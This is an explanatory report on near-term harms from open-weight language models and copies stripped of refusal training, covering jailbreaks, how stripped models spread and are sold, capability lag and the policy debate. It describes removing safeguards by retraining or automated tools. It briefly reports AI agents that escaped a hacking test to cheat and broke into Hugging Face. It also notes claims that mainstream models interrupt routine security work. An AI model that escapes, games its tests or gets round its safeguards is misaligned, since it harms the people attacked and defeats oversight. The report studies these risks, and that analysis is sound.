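# Near-Term Harms from Open-Weight Language Models and Versions Stripped of Safeguards

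## Open-weight models and the kinds of harm at issue

An open-weight language model is an AI system that produces text and whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on computers that a provider controls, and customers use them over the internet. Developers of both kinds build in safeguards against harmful use, but users can remove them from an open-weight model, and the developer will normally never find out. People who study AI disagree about how much harm follows. Some expect open release to put serious crimes within reach of many more people. Others think that criminals already get most of what they need from search engines and older software, and that closing off research would do more harm. Researchers also disagree about whether today's fraud, abuse and cyberattacks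 deserve attention for their own sake or mainly as signs of a danger to humanity as a whole.

### Weights, code and data

A language model predicts, piece by piece, how a text will continue. Its weights are the billions of numbers it uses to make these predictions. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The finished weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

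Few well-known downloadable models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although newspapers often call them all "open source". The Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as open-weight only, and lists OLMo and Pythia, both built for research, among the open-source models.

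Many open-weight models also come with licence conditions. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and Meta's licences forbid certain uses. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. A person who wants to misuse a model can ignore the licence and needs only the weights, not the training data.

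### What a closed provider can do

The provider of a closed model sees the requests users send. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff and software at the company, which makes Claude, flag suspicious activity, and investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. The company then bans the accounts and adjusts its defences. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse.

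A provider can also change or withdraw the model itself. OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, though The Decoder reports that the previous version also flattered them. OpenAI later shut the model down. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, citing a reported jailbreak, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration among security firms that relied on them.

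Nobody could carry out that order on an open-weight model, because there is "no undo button," as Özcan and colleagues put it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models, can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual users. But anyone who has already saved the file still has it and can post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it.

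The division is less clear in practice than these definitions suggest. Moonshot sells access to its open-weight models through its own service, where it can monitor and ban customers as a closed provider can. It loses that control only over copies that other people run. Closed providers also fail to catch some misuse. People have used popular chatbots with working safeguards to plan mass violence, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would also have everything that an open release provides, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

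### Jailbreaks and stripped models

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the weights. Providers also filter the model's inputs and outputs and monitor accounts. A published file includes only the refusal training, so an open-weight model on a private computer runs without the provider's filters and monitoring even if nobody has tampered with it.

A jailbreak is an input, such as a disguised or reworded request, that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid without changing its weights. A stripped model is a copy of an open-weight model whose weights someone has changed so that it rarely or never refuses. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models, but a provider can notice them and train the next version to resist. Stripping is permanent, and whoever does it can share the result, so the next user needs no skill. People have shared several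 thousand such copies on Hugging Face. Stripping does not teach a model anything, so a weak model remains weak even if it never refuses.

People often use "jailbreaking" both for getting past a model's safeguards with clever wording and for stripping the safeguards out. Özcan and colleagues use it for getting past the safeguards of a model whose weights are public. The older use of the word for phones probably contributes to the confusion, since jailbreaking a phone meant altering its software to remove the manufacturer's limits, which is much more like stripping than clever wording. A "jailbroken open model" in a news story is usually a stripped one, since a person who can change the weights, or download a copy that someone else has changed, has little reason to keep looking for prompts that work.

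### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and BLOOM, a large model from a community research project, followed in July 2022. The current wave of open-weight models began with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Meta intended it for researchers, who had to apply for access, but within about a week someone posted the weights publicly. That July, Meta released Llama 2 openly, and the research firm SemiAnalysis regards its largest version as the first open model to approach the frontier. The French company Mistral released its first model that September, and in July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters.

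Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models in 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released in January, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, and Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed. In August, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The models of 2026 are far larger. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, and Amazon released Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model, on December 1.

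The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model on a common index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
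|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The estimate of three or four months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were secret. One likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they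 kept private. A general score can also be a poor guide to a single skill, such as hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

### Who can run them

Downloading a model is usually free, but running it takes memory. All the weights must generally fit in memory at once, so the space needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers have commonly stored each parameter in two bytes. Users often compress that to half a byte, which somewhat reduces quality. The figures below assume the compressed form and exclude the working memory that every model also needs.

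| Model | Parameters | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | About 19 such processors |

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the parameter count for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Very large models often use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which makes them faster, but the rest must still be available.

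A laptop costing about $400 can run a small open-weight model, but it is far too weak for the models that trail the frontier by three months. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, therefore overstates what such a laptop can do when he tells NPR that it lets everybody operate "their own state-of-the-art model". Companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminal groups can run the larger models on their own hardware. Everybody else can rent the hardware, but then a cloud company holds their payment details and can close the account.

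For a person who insists on full privacy, the lag is therefore longer than the headline figure, but it is still limited. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, against 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Within 29 months, a model that runs on a single processor could provide an ability that had been available only through a provider.

### A scale of harm

Most of the harms that people fear from these models fall into one of four levels. At the lowest level, the victims are individuals, such as someone who loses their savings to a scam call. NPR reported that a user of a cybercrime forum wanted AI to make such calls, and that another user referred them to a tool for stripping safeguards from models.

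Harm at the next level is widespread, but society recovers from it. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of open models running on computers that outsiders could reach. Criminals could take over many of these to send spam, write phishing messages or spread disinformation, according to a Reuters account in Aaj News, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

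Mass-casualty harm kills very many people, and the standard example is an attack with an engineered disease. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic's systems refused to help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. A grant application is several steps away from a weapon, but people worried about mass-casualty harm look for this kind of work.

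The most severe category is existential harm. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential catastrophe is global and terminal. If AI systems took lasting control of the world away from people, that would count as existential even if people survived. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

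This scale measures the size of a harm, while "near-term" refers to its timing. Fraud committed with a stripped model this year would be near-term but not existential. An AI takeover within five years would be both, and a recoverable pandemic made possible by a model in the 2050s would be neither. In arguments about AI, "near-term harm" usually means harm that society can recover from and that is happening now or that current and soon-expected models could cause. Such a harm is an early warning if it precedes a larger one and gives people reason and time to act. The capability lag can provide some of that time, because a closed provider may see a new kind of misuse months before anyone can attempt it with an open-weight model on a private machine.

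Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond what other available means allow. If a web search would have served a fraudster equally well, the model provided no uplift, however large the theft. Similarly, marginal risk is the extra risk from publishing a model's weights, compared with a world that has only closed models and existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about assessing marginal risk one release at a time, because small increases compound. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent, even though each increase could have seemed minor on its own.

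## The supply of models with their safeguards removed

Most people who run a stripped model probably download a copy that somebody else altered, often after a third person has compressed it to fit on an ordinary computer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, gives the fullest account of where these copies come from. It traces stripped models from January 2024 to early March 2026 on Hugging Face and on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code.

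### Makers and copiers

The researchers searched Hugging Face for the words makers use to advertise missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and went through everything published by 15 prolific makers. They found 17,727 candidate entries. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30 percent of these as false hits, leaving 12,360.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
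| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61 percent of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the compressed copies and the largest making 36 percent by itself. That account takes conversion requests from the public and has held about 3,000 discussions with requesters. Only 24 percent of the accounts that produced originals also redistribute models.

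Some of the copiers have no particular interest in stripped models. The third-largest, a student, has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6 percent of them stripped. Part of the supply is therefore a by-product of a general service that the whole open-weight community uses.

The share of new entries based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. Most of these entries are based on Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability rather than to a preference for Chinese models, because some of the most prolific makers still work mainly with Western ones. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which a laptop can run, make up 41 percent of all entries.

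Other counts give different totals because they include different models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, inferring from each model's ancestry and training data whether it had safeguards. About three quarters were compressed copies. The total also includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is an early model that Mistral released without moderation, so its downloads don't measure demand for models with their safeguards removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a search for the labels makers attach to their models found more than 6,500 in July 2026.

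### One model's path

Mistral released Mistral-Small-24B as an ordinary open-weight model. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned the creator of a well-known family of stripped models to make a version with its safeguards removed. That version reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of the time. Its weights were posted on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them.

10a Labs found 73 redistributions of the Venice model by community members on Hugging Face, in formats suited to different machines and programs. A model with 24 billion parameters needs 48 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, which few home computers have, but only 12 GB when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Compression does not restore the safeguards. When Lin and colleagues tested compressed copies on harmful requests, the copies answered 68 percent of them, compared with 72 percent for the models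 they were made from.

Finally, programmers built the model into applications. On GitHub, 77 projects use either the Venice model or Venice's paid service. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Their users may not know that Mistral made the underlying model.

If Hugging Face deleted the original stripped version, the 73 copies would remain, because each is a complete model stored under another account and can run without the original. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the stripped models they identified had also spread to five other platforms. The second-largest copier in the 10a Labs data, which had published 936 compressed copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models since the researchers collected their data. The firm reports that further copies persist elsewhere but does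 not say how many.

10a Labs suggests that the large copiers are the main bottleneck in the supply, so action against them would affect more models than action against makers. That is true of the copies already counted, but it may not hold for long, because compression is largely automatic and others could take over. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes an account that once produced many of the most popular compressed models, and the supply kept growing after that account became less active.

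### Faster production

Removing a model's safeguards required a working knowledge of its internals until late 2025, when a programmer released a free tool that automates the process. Makers published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. People who used the tool were more likely to publish a second model than users of some older methods.

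The tool probably does not account for the whole rise. It produced 54 percent of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026. That leaves about 155 a month from other sources, still well above the earlier total of 89. The tool may have produced some of those too, since a fifth of all originals give no indication of how they were made.

Stripped versions now appear within days of a model's release. Within a week of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, Stokel-Walker had found a maker advertising an "unrestricted" version, though few people have the hardware to run it. Qwen4-35B, which Alibaba released on December 2, 2026, is far easier to run. A week after its release, its stripped versions had more than 10 million downloads, according to Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2026).

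Ten million downloads can come from fewer than ten million people, because Hugging Face counts a new download whenever someone sets up a model on another machine, and a rented computer may fetch the file again each time it starts. The total is still large by past standards. Sokhansanj counted 43 million downloads for 8,608 modified models up to September 2025. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38 million, so stripped models were then a small part of what people downloaded.

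### What programmers build with them

10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. Of these, 37 percent are general chatbots, 16 percent are security tools and 16 percent are document-processing programs. A classifier labelled 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

The labels "malicious" and "ambiguous" are both broad and need careful interpretation. "Malicious" covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of erotic fiction. "Ambiguous" covers everything else, so a program that uses a stripped model to summarise documents is classed as ambiguous rather than harmless.

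Human reviewers found a much lower share. Two security specialists working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reading GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most to be benign and 14, or 6 percent, to be malicious. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling, mostly sexual, and none was a hacking tool. 10a Labs found 257 security tools and nine programs devoted to generating malware. The two samples are not directly comparable, because 10a Labs searched later and looked for types of application as well as the names of models, while the earlier team searched only for names. The share of malicious applications could plausibly be anywhere in this range, depending on what one counts.

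New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the stripping tool came out. 10a Labs links the growth to the spread of a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention that program, while 14 percent mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Ease of use seems to matter more to programmers than the number of models on offer. However, the firm did not compare these applications with ordinary AI applications, which were probably increasing too.

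The study's error rate is also unknown, because GPT-5 sorted each entry only once and nobody checked a sample by hand. The researchers did not look at private projects or at ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. An entry on GitHub may have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in total, an average of about seven each. Neither team measured whether anyone had used an application to hurt someone.

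Criminal forums show criminal demand more directly, and Lin and colleagues found little of it there. Of 16,106 listings on three forums, 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users mostly explained how to build a substitute for the criminal chatbots that others sell.

### Paid access

People who lack the hardware or patience to run a stripped model themselves can pay to use one online. One provider, Venice, charges $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words) for its uncensored model and $0.50 for a version meant for role-play. It sells these alongside mainstream models such as Claude and Gemini.

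Abliteration.ai sells to businesses. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models* reports that a co-founder wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers and so "move as fast as possible". Customers can add their own restrictions, but the company had not yet set up robust identity checks. Alby, which charges by the token, advertises that it requires no identity check, account or approval.

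These companies could monitor their customers as closed providers do, but several choose not to. Abliteration.ai retains no customer data by default, and OpenUncensored, which publishes stripped models and sells access to them, says it does not store prompts.

The market also includes companion and role-play services. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these sites, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. The researchers had searched partly in directories of sexual chatbots, so these figures overstate role-play's share of the market. One site, Muah.AI, reported over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Almost half of the 52 sites used models whose licences forbid commercial use.

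### Why people want them

People who strip safeguards from models often describe it as a protest against censorship. In the NPR story that Michigan Public republished, the developer of the automated tool objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and compares AI to a search engine that people can use for many purposes. But Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make current stripping methods possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

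Privacy is another common reason, but it mainly explains why people run models at home, since an unmodified open-weight model on a private computer is just as private as a stripped one. Privacy also helps explain the popularity of re-uploaded copies, because some developers make users log in before downloading a model and, as Sokhansanj notes, a copy from a third party may not require this.

The models' descriptions contain more evidence for fiction than for any other motive. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues examined, makers advertised 3,446 for sexual or dark role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling, but only 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Many models are counted in more than one category.

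Records from OpenUncensored, a paid service, show a different pattern. Tech Times UK reports that the company analysed 150,292 requests from 157 paying customers. Coding agents and other automated programs sent 54 percent of them, and developers who were building the models into software sent another 34 percent. Chat, role-play and creative writing made up about 1 percent. The company suggests that mainstream models interrupt routine work when it involves security tools or sensitive files. These percentages count requests, and one agent can send hundreds for a single task, so a few busy customers could dominate the figures. The records may also understate demand for fiction, because people who want it can download a small model for free. The company keeps no prompts, so it cannot tell what the agents were doing.

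Safeguards can obstruct security staff. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that the company's defenders first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models and failed, because the work required submitting large amounts of real attack data. After a commercial model refused, they turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Neither account describes GLM 5.2 as stripped of safeguards, so the case is better evidence for having an open-weight model at hand than for removing its safeguards.

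Some users want help with a crime, and researchers have a few examples from extremist and criminal forums. Nobody knows what share of users have this aim.

### Loss of quality

Removing a model's safeguards can damage its other abilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general reasoning, before and after their refusal behavior was removed. The altered models did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original score. The researchers suspect that refusal and general ability partly overlap inside the model, so removing refusal also disturbs general ability.

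Makers report much smaller losses. Atomic Chat, which published the most downloaded stripped version of Qwen4-35B, says its version kept 99.7 percent of the original's quality. Sokhansanj also says earlier research found no substantial decline on general tasks. The methods may have improved since the 2025 tests, and the loss may vary from model to model. But makers have an interest in reporting small losses, and the independent tests are the better guide to performance on difficult reasoning. Compressing a stripped model may reduce its accuracy further.

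Removing safeguards also works less completely than the models' labels suggest. When Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, they complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for five unmodified models. A model that no longer refuses may still give a poor answer. Tech Times UK reports that in OpenUncensored's own tests, its version of Qwen4-35B refused one harmful request in 100, compared with 99 for the original, but fully answered only 66.

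## The case for restricting open release

Some researchers, officials and companies think that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models, or should publish them only after testing. They argue that nobody can undo a release, people can remove the safeguards cheaply, dangerous abilities reach open models within months, nobody can monitor private use, and some users mean harm. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, calls open-weight models "unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good".

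Many people who accept these premises do not want a ban. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, makes most of the case for restriction, yet its author does not support regulating open-source AI today. The post responds to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay's proposed defences against misuse include training a model to behave well, running separate programs that block dangerous answers, and denying access to people who abuse it. The post argues that all of these depend on the weights staying on the company's computers, and that the essay never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words.

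### Release cannot be undone

The argument from irreversibility is that a developer who withholds a model by mistake can still publish it later, but cannot undo a mistaken release. A delay for testing can therefore be worthwhile even if the model is probably safe.

Suppose a model has probability p of being dangerous, a test would catch the danger with probability d, and publishing a dangerous model would do harm H. If testing delays the release by m months, and each month costs the public B in lost benefits, testing is worthwhile when p × d × H is greater than m × B. With a 1 percent chance of danger, a test that catches half of dangerous models, and a possible harm of $100 billion, testing prevents $500 million of harm on average. A two-week delay is then worthwhile if the model's benefits are below about $1 billion a month. These figures are invented, but they show why irreversibility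 supports a short delay much better than a permanent ban, under which the lost benefits keep growing.

One developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, point out that DeepSeek's updated R1 beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks and was free to download. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. The think tank proposes a common standard for all developers. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too.

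Restriction could also be hard to reverse. According to the February post, a few companies or wealthy people with early access to powerful AI could lock in their power, perhaps forever, and open models are one of the few checks on them. Özcan and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to models too risky for general release, which would help science but leave the companies in control.

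Özcan and colleagues also warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. This is a fair warning about future models, which will be more capable, but it is less convincing for models that have been public for years, since people have had plenty of time to misuse them.

### Safeguards come off cheaply

Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, reports in a recorded talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the change.

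Developers could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, since removing safeguards cannot add knowledge the model never had. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Özcan and colleagues support this research but say that the methods are at an early stage and that it is still unclear whether retraining can restore what a developer has removed. The premise that safeguards can be removed is therefore well supported for refusal training but unsettled for knowledge left out of the model.

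### Dangerous abilities arrive within months

The British government's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

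On August 17, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned of the danger from this shrinking gap in *The Defender's Window*. OpenAI had limited its models' strongest hacking abilities to trusted defenders, but other companies had since published models only a few months behind. Brockman predicted that the next such model would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his post linked to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

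Brockman made ten recommendations for how organisations can defend themselves, mostly by using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, but he did not ask for restrictions on open models. In September he said on a podcast that any slowdown in AI should mainly cover the companies building the most powerful models and spare open-source ones, according to a Chinese wire report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼：AI“减速”应聚焦前沿模型* (2026).

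Some evidence suggests the alarm was premature. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports these results, though it adds that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the same benchmark.

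A lag of several months also gives people time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that if the closed models are trustworthy, they will have about six months to warn people and plan a defence against AI takeover. Alexander finds deliberate misuse more troubling, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is more optimistic about it. He expects that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments would have far more powerful AI systems that would probably find and stop them.

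The February post replies that AI can already give some help with biological weapons, while the "army of superintelligences" that Kokotajlo imagines is "nowhere to be found". Kokotajlo's defence would also require worldwide surveillance, which would threaten basic freedoms and be hard for governments to agree on. Amodei adds that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defending a population would take years. A six-month lag may leave enough time to repair many important computer systems, but it is too short to develop a vaccine and deliver it to everyone, so it offers less protection against biological attacks than against hacking.

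### Private use and malicious users

Most people who want to use the largest open models must rent hardware or pay a service, which makes private use harder. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that the companies providing this access are often best placed to act on misuse. This is a good reply to the case for restriction where a provider keeps records and checks its customers, but several sellers of stripped models choose not to, and it does not apply to a small model running on the user's own laptop.

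Keeping a model's weights private does not make it safe. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed an open letter warning that closed models too can be "breached, misused, or fail". In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for a hacking test, and they escaped to cheat on it. However, OpenAI could respond by changing its procedures and training models less often, whereas nobody could do that for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

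Criminal demand for uncensored models may be small, since Lin and colleagues found little interest in them on criminal forums. People who favour restriction reply that even a few users would justify it if each could kill thousands. Amodei worries most about disturbed people who want to kill but lack the skill, which a capable model could supply. This argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for fraud, where each offender does limited damage.

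### Ban, threshold, delay or test

Hardly anyone publicly defends a ban on all open-weight models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for one every three to five months. Amodei wrote in a statement that his company published on July 27 that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

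American officials have considered narrower measures against Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table"; the Entity List is a trade blacklist. Another proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The officials mainly objected to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which they regard as theft of American technology. Their case for sanctions therefore depends more on trade than on misuse.

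An ability threshold would prevent open release only for models above a certain level of danger. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models more openly as they demonstrate more safety, and accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on August 5, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary safety reviews. Later that month, the White House reportedly decided to include them once they match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*.

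Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block the release of any model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Imminent risk is hard to show for a model that nobody has used yet, and with open weights the government would have to act before publication.

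Z.ai has tried delayed release. It planned to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launch while vetted security partners tested the model. Özcan and colleagues propose a longer delay for the riskiest models, with credentialed researchers getting access first, as they do with medical databases such as the UK Biobank. A delay helps only if people use the time to fix weaknesses.

Required testing has the widest support. Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says whether open models are riskier should be judged from the results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked in September for mandatory evaluation before deployment, along with independent assessment and incident reporting. An essay in Tech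 Policy Press calls banning open models a "terrible idea" but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

These testing proposals leave open what happens when a model fails. The test is only a warning if the developer may release the model anyway. If the government can block the release, the test becomes an ability threshold for publication. Testers would also need to examine a copy with its safeguards removed, because some users will run the model that way.

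### Who gains from restriction

Companies that sell closed models would benefit if rivals could not give away similar ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones.

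Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but that this "has never been my goal". The tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's own models. His reply answers the charge that he wants a ban, but Anthropic could still profit from his other proposals. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, and both measures would slow the companies that publish many of the strongest open models. His main stated reason is fear of authoritarian governments with superior AI, followed by misuse.

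Some critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and attributes this to the company's business interests. A company could want strict rules for its rivals and light ones for itself, so this accusation and the opposite one could both be true.

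Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Microsoft organised the open letter, and Nvidia, which signed it, sells the processors that run these models. OpenAI also signed, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues for stopping frontier development instead of banning open weights, and discloses working for a company that serves open models.

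The companies' financial motive does not make their claims false. The British institute sells no models, and its measurements support the claim that open models are only months behind closed ones. Claims that only the companies can check, such as what their unreleased models can do, warrant more doubt.

### What should follow a dangerous release

If this view is right, a dangerous release should have visible effects within a year or two. Stripped copies would spread within days, but that would prove little because stripped copies of ordinary models already do. Investigators should find the model on the computers of people who carried out serious attacks, including some who had never shown the necessary skill and some whom closed providers had banned.

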